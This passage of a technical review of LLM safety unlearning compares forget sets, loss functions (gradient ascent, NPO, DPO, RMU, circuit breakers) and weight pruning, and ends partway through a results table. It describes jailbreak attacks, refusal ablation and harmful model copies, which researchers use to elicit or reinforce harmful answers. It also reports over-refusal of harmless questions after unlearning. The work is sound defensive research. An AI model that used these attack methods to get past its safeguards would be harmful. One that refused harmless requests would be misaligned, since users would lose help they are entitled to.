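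Constrained Knowledge Unlearning replaces the retain set with a restriction on which weights can change. Li and colleagues ran harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection through the model and scored each weight by

importance = | weight × gradient of the loss |

A high score means that a small proportional change in the weight would noticeably affect the model's harmless answers. They froze the highest-scoring weights and trained the rest on the harmful pairs alone, so they used harmless data to choose which weights to freeze but not to train the model. Choosing weights by score gave a lower attack success rate than choosing them at random (1.20 per cent against 2.16) and a higher general score (57.85 against 57.42).

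### Holding out questions

Testing a model on its training questions shows only whether it learned to handle those questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the 100 held-out HarmBench questions, which differ from the training questions in topic as well as wording.

Eraser's second test set is less independent because it covers the same topics as the training data. Lu and colleagues combined each of AdvBench's 139 topics with three new question templates to make 417 questions, which test whether the protection holds when the wording changes. Li and colleagues used the same set for Constrained Knowledge Unlearning and added a separate collection called MaliciousInstruct.

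Zou and colleagues wanted to test on HarmBench, so they discarded any generated example whose BLEU score against a standard HarmBench request exceeded 0.3. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, so this filter catches near-copies but not paraphrases. "How do I bake a plum tart?" and "Explain the preparation of a pastry case filled with damsons" would pass as different questions, although nearly the same recipe would answer both.

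The retain set can overlap with a test in the same way. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, and researchers use it to check whether a model refuses too much. Zou and colleagues put it in their retain set, so they measured excessive refusal on 500 real user requests from another collection. Zhang and colleagues kept it for testing, although they acknowledged that training on it would probably have reduced unnecessary refusals.

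Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on answers to held-out questions, but the same uncensored model wrote both these and the training answers. Some of the rise in perplexity could therefore reflect that model's style rather than the harmful content. Held-out answers from a second model would have separated the two.

### The target model's answers or another model's

None of the answers in the table above came from the model that had to unlearn them. Yao and colleagues state that this doesn't matter, because the examples represent a general concept such as harmfulness, and the unlearning should spread to similar text. Lu and colleagues say their intuition is that different answers to the same question should resemble each other, so forgetting one should weaken the rest. Li and colleagues repeat this intuition and cite work by Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues, but that work addressed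 a different question, how fine-tuning undoes safety training.

Zhang and colleagues sampled two answers to a request for weapon instructions and two to a request for an article denying the scale of a genocide. The two sets of instructions relied on much the same knowledge, while the two articles used different arguments. So it looks safer to assume that answers to the same request resemble each other when they describe procedures than when they try to persuade, although two requests are very little evidence.

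Zhang and colleagues also found that answers from one model can reduce compliance with harmful requests in unrelated models. Their answers came from a relative of Llama, and training on them cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreak prompts on held-out questions from 74.2 to 1.7 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 42.7 to 0.2 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

This is good evidence about compliance but much weaker evidence about knowledge. The training could have taught Mistral to avoid the general form of a harmful answer without removing facts that Wizard-Vicuna, a Llama relative, never mentioned. Size could add to the mismatch, because Wizard-Vicuna has 30 billion parameters, about four times as many as the Llama-2-7B-Chat model that learned to forget its answers. The larger model may know things that the smaller one doesn't.

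A researcher could settle the question by training two copies of one model on the same questions, one with the model's own elicited answers and the other with borrowed answers, and then trying to recover the knowledge from both. None of the papers in the table reports this comparison. Until someone makes it, borrowed answers are a reasonable choice for reducing compliance across many topics. The target model's own answers are the safer choice for removing particular facts, so some methods generate the forget set from the target model's own knowledge.

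### Many topics or more detail

A developer who has time to check only a limited amount of text could collect short answers on many topics that the model already refuses, or long answers on a few. The right balance depends on whether the developer wants to reduce the model's compliance with harmful requests or remove its harmful knowledge.

The evidence favours a broad forget set for unlearning compliance with harmful requests. It includes Zou and colleagues' experiment with six categories and Zhang and colleagues' results on topics absent from training. According to Zhang and colleagues, unlearning spreads to those topics partly because harmful answers have similar representations inside the model, and partly because phrases and steps, such as using false identification, recur across topics. A hundred varied questions will contain many of these shared elements.

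A short answer is less useful for removing knowledge because it contains so little of it. "Bake the tart until golden" leaves out the quantities, temperatures and order of steps that a full recipe includes, so unlearning it could leave the model's knowledge of those details intact.

Length also changes how much each example counts. Eraser's unlearning objective is

loss = (1/*N*) × Σ over answers × Σ over tokens log *p*(token | question and earlier tokens)

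where *N* is the number of answers, and training pushes the loss down. The sum has one term for every token, so a recipe of 400 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as an answer of 40. A forget set with 90 short answers and 10 long ones would have 3,600 tokens from the short answers and 4,000 from the long ones, so the ten long answers would supply more than half the terms. Very long answers may also lose their endings, since Lu and colleagues cut training texts at 2,048 tokens.

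These studies don't vary how detailed the answers are while keeping the number of topics or the total amount of text fixed, so the case for detailed answers rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

### Subtracting a harmful weight change

Liu and colleagues use harmful pairs in a different way. Instead of pushing the model away from each answer, they train a copy of it to give harmful answers, measure how its weights changed, and move the original model's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction:

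harmful change = harmful copy − original

unlearned model = original − harmful change

Harmful training moves a model's weights in a direction that makes it more harmful, so moving them the opposite way should make it less harmful. For example, if harmful training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting the 0.03 change from the original weight gives 0.47 for the unlearned model.

One weakness of the plain version is that training on 80 tart recipes also teaches the copy to write in numbered steps and use kitchen vocabulary, and subtraction would reverse those changes too. Subtraction may also miss harmful knowledge that the training pairs didn't cover.

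Liu and colleagues therefore trained the harmful copy on three objectives. It learned the harmful answer to each question, along with randomly chosen harmful answers to other questions to make the material more varied. The third objective pushed its answers to ordinary questions away from the original model's. The researchers wanted the copy to learn this damaging change so that subtracting the copy's weight changes would reverse it. This reasoning assumes that reversing the sign of a weight change roughly reverses its effect, which may not hold for large changes.

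They compared this with plain subtraction on pretrained models that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. On Llama-2-7B, their method's rate of harmful answers was 10 to 19 times lower than that of similarly useful baselines, including plain subtraction. The harmful pairs were the same, so the extra objectives mattered.

Harmful fine-tuning of an aligned model mainly removes its refusals, since the model usually has the harmful knowledge already. Reversing that change could make the model refuse more firmly without removing the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues applied subtraction methods to aligned models, but they measured refusals and attack success, which can't distinguish lost knowledge from firmer refusal.

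### Handling the data

A checked forget set is more dangerous than the raw answers it came from, because someone has removed the refusals, the vague replies and perhaps the mistakes. Unlearning by subtraction also creates a harmful model, which needs at least as much protection as the forget set.

The papers offer little guidance on who should hold this material. Zhang and colleagues list the licences of the public datasets they used and say they used them only for research. In their ethics statement, they argue that better defences justify the work, but don't discuss access to the harmful answers or how to store them. They also print long extracts from such answers. Li and colleagues warn readers about offensive text and explain that the views in it come from the model, not from them.

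Most of the papers link to public code, and the main ingredients are public too. Anyone can download AdvBench and an uncensored model and produce answers much like Eraser's, so keeping that forget set secret would achieve little. Secrecy matters more for answers that specialists have corrected or that came from a more capable private model. WMDP raised the same problem with questions alone, and its public release leaves out the most sensitive ones.

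Harmful answers are redacted inconsistently. Lu and colleagues shorten the ones in their figures with ellipses, but one caption gives lack of space as the reason. Redacting a procedure should remove the quantities, materials and steps that make it work, and cutting for length may leave those in. For most purposes, a researcher could publish the questions, refusals, retain set and checking criteria, and give the harmful answers only to people who need to reproduce the training.

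## Matching the forget set to what the model knows

A forget set borrowed from another model can omit knowledge that the target model has and include knowledge that it never learned. Kim and colleagues call the omission "under unlearning" and the addition "out-of-knowledge unlearning". They predicted how each would affect a model, then tested their predictions using facts they had planted in one.

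### Predicting the damage from gradients

The analysis uses gradient ascent, the simplest kind of unlearning. A model's loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. Ordinary training lowers the loss, and gradient ascent raises it for the answers in the forget set. The gradient of a set of examples has one number per weight, which measures how quickly the loss on those examples would rise if that weight increased. A step of size η changes the weights θ to

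θ′ = θ + η *g*(forget)

where *g*(forget) is the gradient of the forget set. To estimate what this does to the loss on some other set of examples, multiply the change in each weight by that set's gradient for the same weight, and add up the results. Each weight has moved by η times its entry in *g*(forget), so

change in loss ≈ η × *g*(forget) · *g*(set)

The dot product is positive when the step also makes the other set's answers less likely, and close to zero when the step does not change their likelihood. The estimate is first-order, so it is reliable only for one small step.

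In a toy model with two weights and a step size of 0.01, the tart recipes in the forget set have the gradient (3, 1), so an unlearning step raises their loss by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10. A memorised recipe that the developer left out has the gradient (0, 2), as does the retain set on other baking, so the same step raises both losses by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The omitted recipe becomes slightly less likely, but only through a general decline that affects the other baking text equally.

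The developer then adds an equal number of almond cream recipes that the model never learned, whose gradient is (1, 5). The forget set's gradient becomes the average of the two, (2, 3). The loss on the known recipes now rises by 0.09, a little less than before, while the loss on the retain set rises by 0.06, three times as much as before. Adding the almond cream recipes therefore does more damage to the retain set without helping the model forget anything it knew.

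Unfamiliar text can also produce larger gradients. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the loss changes at a rate of *p* − 1 as that token's raw score rises. The rate is −0.01 for a memorised token with *p* = 0.99 and −0.90, ninety times as large, for an unfamiliar one with *p* = 0.10. Early in training, a few unfamiliar answers could therefore outweigh many memorised ones.

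### The test on invented authors

TOFU is a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the data researchers train it on. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on all 20 answers for 180 authors and on ten answers for each of the other 20. For each of these 20, they put five of the ten trained answers in the forget set and left out the other five. In a second version, they also added five answers per author that the model had not been trained on. The table gives the probability of the correct answer before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

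| Questions | Before | Forget set of known facts | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts left out of it | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| The other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

When the forget set contained only half of the facts the model knew about a person, the other half became about as improbable as facts about unrelated authors, so the unlearning had no special effect on them. Adding facts the model had never learned hardly changed how well it forgot the requested ones, but did much more damage to its knowledge of other authors. The omitted facts also became less likely, but only in proportion to that general damage.

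This experiment used gradient ascent without a retain set, which most safety unlearning includes and which should repair some of the damage. It also tested private facts about invented people, so applying its results to harmful knowledge is an inference. Forgetting could spread further among harmful answers than it did in TOFU, because two dangerous procedures may share materials and steps, while an author's birthplace can't be inferred from her father's profession. Zhang and colleagues did see effects on held-out harmful questions, but these were mainly a fall in compliance, so they don't establish whether forgetting spreads further. The damage from unlearning text the model never learned seems more likely to carry over to harmful knowledge, because its explanation doesn't depend on the topic.

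### Questioning the model

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose CONFS (short for "confession to forget set"), which builds the forget set from the target model's own claims. They give the model a person's name and ask it five times for everything it remembers. GPT-4o then breaks the claims into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. If a value has details of its own, the target model gets a follow-up question, such as when a book it named came out. It can reply that it doesn't know. GPT-4o turns each fact into a question with a short answer.

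The last step removes claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently. The target model answers each question five more times, and a small classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original. A claim stays if the average probability is below 0.7. This tests consistency rather than truth, so a falsehood that the model always repeats will stay in the forget set. Kim and colleagues want to keep such falsehoods because the model would also give them to users.

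For the 20 TOFU authors, the check cut the set from 757 items to 300. They compared both versions with the 400 answers in TOFU's own forget set, using

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of constructed items that match a true one, and recall is the share of true items that the constructed set recovers. Precision rose from 0.227 to 0.430 and recall stayed at about 0.38, so F1 rose from 0.283 to 0.402. A much larger set of 4,000 items, built with the method of another benchmark, scored only 0.195. The scoring was strict, since a single item had to cover the whole of a true answer. More than half of the true answers counted as missing were partly present.

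Better agreement did not always improve unlearning. With gradient ascent, the check raised the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.589 to 0.621 and barely affected forgetting. When the training also used a retain set, the check increased forgetting but lowered that probability from 0.892 to 0.781.

Under gradient ascent alone, the true forget set left other authors' answers at a probability of 0.331, far below the 0.621 for CONFS, although it matched the model's knowledge perfectly. With a retain set, it did better than CONFS on both forgetting and retention. Matching is evidently only one of the things that determine the damage to other answers, and a retain set may matter as much.

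Aligned models refuse harmful questions, so someone using CONFS to build a safety forget set would have to question an ablated copy of the model or use a jailbreak. Kim and colleagues also say that procedures may need different treatment from facts about people. Splitting the tart recipe into separate facts, for example, loses the order of its steps.

### Textbook chapters

A field such as biosecurity is too broad to cover by asking about one name, so Zhu and colleagues planned their synthetic textbook in stages. GPT-4o-mini listed ten subfields, then wrote 20 points per subfield for each of four kinds of reader, from primary school pupils to doctoral students, for a total of 800 points. It then wrote five chapters on every point, and the 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

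They compared this with the documents collected for WMDP. Their score for a forget set is

utility = (percentage fall in accuracy on the target field − average percentage fall on general tests) ÷ 2

For example, the textbook cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 67.5 to 31.8 per cent, a relative fall of 52.9 per cent, and cut its general scores by 9.9 per cent. The utility is (52.9 − 9.9) ÷ 2 = 21.5.

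The biology documents scored 22.4 and the biology textbook 17.8, averaged over two models and three training methods. In cybersecurity the documents averaged 15.0 and the textbook 17.3, but only because the documents scored very low in one of the six combinations of model and method. Zhu and colleagues call the textbook comparable to the expert collection. That seems fair for cybersecurity, but in biology the documents scored higher in five of the six combinations.

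This may be partly because a textbook for all ages drifts from the subject. For example, a printed sample from the biosecurity set discusses tea drinking in Asian countries. The staged plan did make the text more varied, and it helped in biology. When GPT-4o-mini wrote chapters without a plan, average utility fell from 17.8 to 14.2. The plan made little difference in cybersecurity.

GPT-4o-mini may know things that the target model doesn't, so Zhu and colleagues also had Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B write biosecurity textbooks. They tried each book on both models with one training method. The table gives the utilities.

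| Source of the forget set | Unlearning in Mistral-7B | Unlearning in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents | 29.36 | 26.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.52 | 21.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.95 | 18.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.68 | 12.68 |

Mistral did better with its own textbook than with GPT-4o-mini's, as expected if matching the model's knowledge matters. But Llama-3 did worse with its own textbook than with either of the others. Llama-3's textbook was also the worst one for Mistral, so the quality of the writing seems to have mattered more than whose knowledge it came from. For the Harry Potter novels, a harmless subject, textbooks by all three models gave nearly the same results.

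Safety training could explain the difference between the subjects. Llama-3 may write about biosecurity only in general terms, while Mistral, which refuses less, may go into more detail. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this. If this explanation is right, the text a model generates about a sensitive field will leave out details that its safety training discourages, and a forget set made from that text will have the same gaps.

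### Probing for what the model leaves out

BiForget, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) present in *From Domains to Instances*, tries to fill such gaps. The target model writes the whole forget set, and GPT-5 only supplies some of the question templates. The target model first lists topics in the field, then answers questions about each one at several levels of randomness. After each batch, a program measures how much the collected answers vary in meaning, and this stage ends when new answers no longer add variety.

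The next stage looks for knowledge that those questions missed. It collects 1,000 answers with jailbreak prompts. It also has the model write its own questions and answers. It keeps those in which even the least probable tokens are fairly probable, a sign that the model memorised the material.

Xu and colleagues tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three unlearning methods. One, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards random values. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 25 on all three tests.

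| Method | Forget set | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| RMU | WMDP documents | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| RMU | GPT-4o-mini textbook | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| RMU | BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |
| ELM | WMDP documents | 32.2 | 27.1 | 61.6 |
| ELM | GPT-4o-mini textbook | 60.2 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| ELM | BiForget | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.3 |
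| OBLIVIATE | WMDP documents | 32.1 | 25.7 | 61.7 |
| OBLIVIATE | GPT-4o-mini textbook | 59.2 | 28.0 | 57.5 |
| OBLIVIATE | BiForget | 24.4 | 26.5 | 61.0 |

Under every unlearning method, BiForget removed more biology knowledge than the documents did, with less than half as much text. In cybersecurity, the documents removed more under every method. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of cybersecurity, which restricts what it can write. But the documents removed some knowledge that the model's own text didn't, so the model must have had more knowledge of cybersecurity than its text contained.

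Small differences in this table shouldn't count for much. Zhu and colleagues also used ELM and the WMDP documents on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they report 56.7 per cent on biology where Xu and colleagues report 32.2. This 24-point gap presumably comes from how each group tuned the training, and it is larger than any difference between BiForget and the documents.

There is less evidence for the probing stage by itself. Xu and colleagues left it out in one experiment, on the Harry Potter novels, and measured how well an attacker could tell which texts the model had been trained on. The score should be within 5 points of zero. It was −15.1 with probing and −24.5 without, so probing helped but not enough. The experiment used gradient ascent, which also made the model unusable by reducing its score to zero on material it was meant to retain. The result may not hold for gentler training.

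### Whose text comes closest

Xu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the target model is the best author. If similar texts have similar gradients, then

difference between the gradients ≤ *L* × distance between the texts

where the gradients are those of the synthetic set and the true forget set, and *L* limits how fast gradients change as the text changes. The target model learned from the true data, so they expect its writing to be closer to that data than another model's, and conclude that its gradient will be closer too.

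The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula, which only sets a ceiling on the difference. If the ceiling is 4 for the target model's text and 6 for another model's, the actual differences could still be 3 and 2. The claim that the target model's text is closer is also an assumption, and Llama-3's poor biosecurity textbook suggests that it can be wrong when the model withholds information about the subject.

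They tested the idea with Harry Potter, comparing a target model trained on the books with two general models. They measured how far each model's text lay from the phrase "Harry Potter" on a two-dimensional map of meanings. The distance was 14.9 for the target model, 18.0 for Llama-3-8B and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-14B. The target model's lead over Llama-3-8B is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of its own result over five random seeds, which was 2.8. The distance also measures only how closely the text relates to Harry Potter, not whether it matches what the model knows. The comparison of biosecurity textbooks is more informative because it measured unlearning, but its results were mixed.

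### When the elicited answers are wrong

Elicited answers can contain mistakes that the model wouldn't otherwise make, as the jailbreak tax shows. A developer who puts a wrong baking temperature in the forget set is training the model to forget something it never learned. The TOFU results suggest that this would damage the model and remove little knowledge.

However, most of a recipe with one wrong temperature still reflects the model's knowledge. The model also generated the mistake, so it may assign the mistake a fairly high probability, and the mistake may produce a smaller gradient than a fact from outside the model would.

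*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on factual errors. Its method, MAGE, starts from a famous person's name, questions the target model repeatedly, and favours the associations that come up most often, without checking whether they are true. With gradient ascent, MAGE's forget set lowered the model's score on facts about the chosen people from 0.678 to 0.537. A manually checked set written from Wikipedia passages lowered it only to 0.596. Both sets left the score on related facts at 0.638.

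A forget set that nobody has checked for truth can therefore work, but these scores don't show how many errors it contained. The design of MAGE may also have made any errors matter less. Each question describes something about a person, the answer is that person's name, and the training acts only on the answer. A question that credits a singer with someone else's song still trains the model not to give the singer's name. In a harmful procedure, the mistake would be in the answer, so the training would act on it directly.

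Damaged text in a forget set is less of a worry than false text. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the WMDP documents before using them for unlearning on Zephyr-7B. Unlearning worked about as well when a language model had reworded the documents, and when up to about 30 per cent of the tokens were missing, but it grew weaker when more were missing. An elicited answer with odd phrasing or a few gaps should therefore still be usable. The result doesn't cover factual errors, such as a wrong temperature, because all the changes tested kept the meaning of the text.

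BiForget trains models on jailbroken answers. When Xu and colleagues left only those answers out of the Harry Potter set, the score for detecting training texts worsened from −15.1 to −22.7, so the answers were useful overall. But that comparison doesn't separate accurate answers from mistaken ones, so the effect of a jailbreak's mistakes remains unclear. The harmless mathematics and biology questions that Nikolić and colleagues used would allow a direct test. A researcher could collect a model's answers to them with and without a jailbreak, unlearn each collection in a separate copy of the model, and compare what the two copies lost. Until then, a developer can ask for each answer in several ways and keep only the steps that recur, which should remove mistakes caused by a single jailbreak.

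## What a model loses when it unlearns elicited answers

A forget set supplies the harmful answers, and the training objective, or loss, determines how training on them changes the model. Some losses make the model less likely to generate these answers, while others disrupt its activations when it processes them as input.

### Where the harmful answer enters the loss

Gradient ascent pushes down the log probability of every answer in the forget set. The push is as strong at a probability of one in a billion as at one in two, so the loss has no lowest value and the damage to the rest of the model can keep growing. Lu and colleagues therefore capped this part of the loss in Eraser:

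capped loss = max(0, threshold + average log probability of the harmful answers)

Once the average falls below minus the threshold, the capped loss is zero, and only the terms that protect refusals and general knowledge still change the model. The tested thresholds ranged from 1 to 5. At 3 the AIM jailbreak prompt stopped working altogether, but general ability recovered fully only at 1 and 2, and the final choice was 2. If the threshold applies to an average per token, as its size suggests, the capped loss reaches zero when perplexity reaches e², or about 7.4.

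Safe Unlearning, the method that Zhang and colleagues put together for their comparison, needs no cap because its push fades. It adapts an existing loss called negative preference optimisation:

harmful-answer loss = −log σ(−β log *r*)

Here *r* is the probability that the model in training gives the harmful answer, divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how soon the push fades. The formula simplifies to log(1 + *r*^β). *r* starts at 1, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.5, an answer that has become 10,000 times less likely has a loss of about 0.01, and the push on its log probability is about 2 per cent of its starting strength.

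The full loss adds two terms:

total = α × harmful-answer loss + γ × refusal loss + retain loss

The refusal loss is the negative log probability of the refusal paired with each harmful question. The retain loss is the same quantity for ordinary answers in the retain set, and α and γ are weights.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model to prefer one answer to another, puts the harmful answer and the refusal into a single comparison:

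loss = −log σ(β log *r*(refusal) − β log *r*(harmful answer))

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between its refusal term and its harmful-answer term. A model can widen this gap by making the refusal more likely while barely changing the harmful answer. The smaller β is, the wider the gap must be to make the loss low. Zhang and colleagues tested DPO with a large and a small β, and they count it as unlearning only when it makes harmful answers much less likely, as it does with a small β.

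RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, doesn't mention probabilities at all. The harmful answer enters as text, and the loss concerns the activations at one chosen layer:

harmful-answer loss = average over tokens *t* of ‖*m*(*t*) − *c u*‖²

In this formula, *m*(*t*) is the model's activation for token *t*, *u* is a random direction of length 1 that the researcher fixes before training, and *c* sets the target's length. The double bars stand for distance. If a token of the tart recipe has the activation (3, 4), *u* is (1, 0) and *c* is 5, the target is (5, 0) and the squared distance is 4 + 16 = 20. Training reduces the squared distance for every harmful token, while a second term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to their original values.

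Circuit breakers, the method of Zou and colleagues described earlier, have no target:

harmful-answer loss = max(0, cosine between the original activation and the new one)

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), any new activation at right angles to it, such as (4, −3), brings the loss to zero.

Neither RMU nor circuit breakers train the model to give a particular response in place of a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models with circuit breakers often answered jailbreaks with harmless nonsense, whereas models after Safe Unlearning usually gave a fluent refusal. Dang, Pham and colleagues offer an explanation for nonsense from RMU models in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. If training succeeds, all harmful text produces nearly the same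 activation, so the later layers can't distinguish harmful passages, and the scores for the next token become close to random. When they tested Zephyr-7B on 3,260 WMDP questions, the top score at each step, a sign of the model's confidence, was generally lower after RMU. Activations in later layers tend to need a larger *c*, and training doesn't converge when *c* is too small.

### A hundred unseen questions

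Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in each of these ways except plain gradient ascent, using the same 100 harmful questions, and then attacked it with 100 held-out ones. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the perplexity of harmful answers to the held-out questions. "Refusal training" used the refusals but not the harmful answers.

| Training | Hand-written prompts | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity |
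|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 1.71 |
| Refusal training | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 1.74 |
| DPO, large β | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 2.2 |
| DPO, small β | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 |

The two DPO rows give the cleanest comparison because only β differs. Making the harmful answers much less probable cut the success rate of hand-written prompts from 24.1 to 0.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence has to make harmful answers very improbable, but perplexities in the hundreds of thousands may be unnecessary. Eraser apparently stopped at a perplexity near 7, and AIM still succeeded on only 0.6 per cent of requests. However, Eraser started from Llama 2, which already refused more reliably.

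Refusal training does badly in this table partly because it used only plain questions. Lu and colleagues tested a stronger version on Llama 2. They attacked the model in three ways, collected the prompts that worked, and trained it to refuse them. They then tried an attack that was not used in that training, in which another language model rewords each request persuasively. This attack succeeded on 67.3 per cent of AdvBench requests before the training, 13.7 per cent after the stronger refusal training, and 8.8 per cent after Eraser. Unlearning still did better, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 54.3 and 0.8 per cent. Unlearning also required no jailbreak prompts and avoided the 2.3-point loss in general ability that refusal training caused.

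PAIR was the most successful attack on the Llama model after Safe Unlearning. It succeeded more often on Mistral-7B, where Safe Unlearning cut its success rate from 73 to 26 per cent. RMU cut GCG's success rate on Mistral from 87 to 23 per cent but left PAIR's at 52. Dang and colleagues give a reason to expect such a difference. If every version of a harmful prompt leads to the same activation, the gradients GCG uses are close to zero and can't guide its search, but PAIR doesn't use gradients. A low success rate for GCG may therefore mean that the search failed, and a better search might still find a prompt that works.

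### Why the effect spreads

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that harmful answers have similar representations, which they base on a two-dimensional map of Llama's last-layer activations. Plain harmful questions lay close together on the map, but the same questions in jailbreak prompts fell into several new groups. This would explain why a model that has learned to refuse the plain questions misses the disguised ones. Harmful answers, given to the model without any question, formed a group apart from harmless answers. Training the model to make some of these harmful answers less likely would then make similar ones less likely too.

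In the tart town, someone could request a recipe through a poem, a computer program or a scene in a bakery, and each request would look different to the model. The requested recipe would look much the same every time, and a recipe for a cherry tart would look much like it.

The map is suggestive, but it can't show whether answers lie close together because they share a subject, a tone or a layout. The researchers also didn't test whether breaking up the group would stop the spread. Some of the spread could come from phrases and steps that recur across harmful answers, even without any grouping.

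The rise in perplexity may partly reflect the uncensored model's style. The attack results don't have this problem, because the target model writes its own answers in the attacks.

After Safe Unlearning, the model resisted attacks nearly as well on unseen questions as on those used in training. Hand-written prompts succeeded on 0.1 per cent of the training questions and 0.8 per cent of the unseen ones, and PAIR succeeded on 14 and 15 per cent. The perplexity of harmful answers was 1.73 million on the training questions and 589,000 on the unseen ones. If the training had mainly removed the facts in the hundred answers it used, the model should have been clearly safer on the training questions. Mistral shows a larger gap under PAIR, 17 against 26 per cent, but with 100 questions in each set this could be due to chance.

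### Where it fails

The spread has limits. When Zhang and colleagues used the GCG attack in the AIR-Bench test described earlier, the failures that did not rely on a particular harmful fact mostly concerned discrimination and bias, harm to children, and hate and toxicity. Those that depended on context often concerned operational misuse, violence and extremism, privacy, and sexual content.

Some of the context-dependent failures may not be failures of unlearning. If bakers outside the town can legally discuss plum tarts, a model that answers a question about tart tins has done nothing clearly wrong, and whether its answer counts as a failure depends on whose rules the judge applies. The ranking of categories is also rough, because each category had only 15 questions, so a single answer changes its rate by nearly seven percentage points.

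A larger forget set might help with a procedure that the first one missed. It would probably help less with the open-ended requests where PAIR mostly succeeded, because a model can write a misleading article from ordinary facts that it has to keep.

### Refusing harmless questions

Unlearning can also make a model refuse harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill time while the dough rises. Zhang and colleagues measured how many of 250 such questions from XSTest each model refused.

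| Training | Llama-3.1-8B refused (%) | Mistral-7B refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Refusal training | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| DPO, large β | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| DPO, small β | 35.6 | 24.4 |
| RMU | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 29.6 | 7.2 |

After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 74 of the 250 questions, up from 10. With circuit breakers, it refused 13. On Mistral, circuit breakers led to more refusals than Safe Unlearning, so the amount of excessive refusal depends on the model as well as the method.

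On Llama, the two methods that both sharply reduce harmful answers and train the model on refusals have the highest refusal rates. Refusal training alone hardly raised the rate, and the two methods without refusals raised it less. Perhaps a model that has lost its compliant openings refuses any question that looks dangerous, if training has also taught it to refuse. Safe Unlearning's low rate on Mistral doesn't fit this explanation well. The refusal rate may also understate the harm done by circuit breakers, because a garbled reply to a harmless question is also useless but may not count as a refusal.

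The problem did not show up on standard tests. Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 6.74 to 6.78 after Safe Unlearning, and its MMLU score fell by only 0.4 points.

The refusals seem to depend on how a question sounds. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions that require the same knowledge as the harmful answers, such as questions about lawful uses of a tool that also features in a crime. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97 per cent of them and Mistral to 99 per cent. So the model that refused nearly a third of the alarming-sounding questions had kept most of the related knowledge.

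The choice of training data can reduce this loss. Lu and colleagues asked 150 harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as the hazards of firearms, and a model trained with Eraser refused only one more than the original model did (0.66 percentage points). Refusal training and two other defences raised the refusal rate much more. Eraser's training data included the original model's harmless answers about things named in the harmful answers, which may be why it raised the rate less.

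### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Researchers can also use elicited answers to find the weights that produce them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, with Llama-3.1-8B and with Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion parameters. They ablated each model's refusals, collected its answers to AdvBench requests, and multiplied every weight of the original model by the gradient of the loss on those answers to get a score. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would raise the loss and make the harmful answers less probable. For example, a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of −0.5 scores −0.2, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.2. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning scored weights in a similar way but ignored the sign. Orgad and colleagues took the most negative weights, spared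 any that also mattered for harmless Alpaca instructions, and set the rest to zero.

They distinguish this method, pruning, from unlearning, which aims to erase what a model knows. They wanted to disable the model's ability to generate harmful content. They use the harmful answers to locate weights and do not then train the model on them. The target model also generated these answers itself, unlike the answers in most of the forget sets described earlier.

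Pruning about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights was enough, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning. The role-play attack combines translated requests with AIM.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
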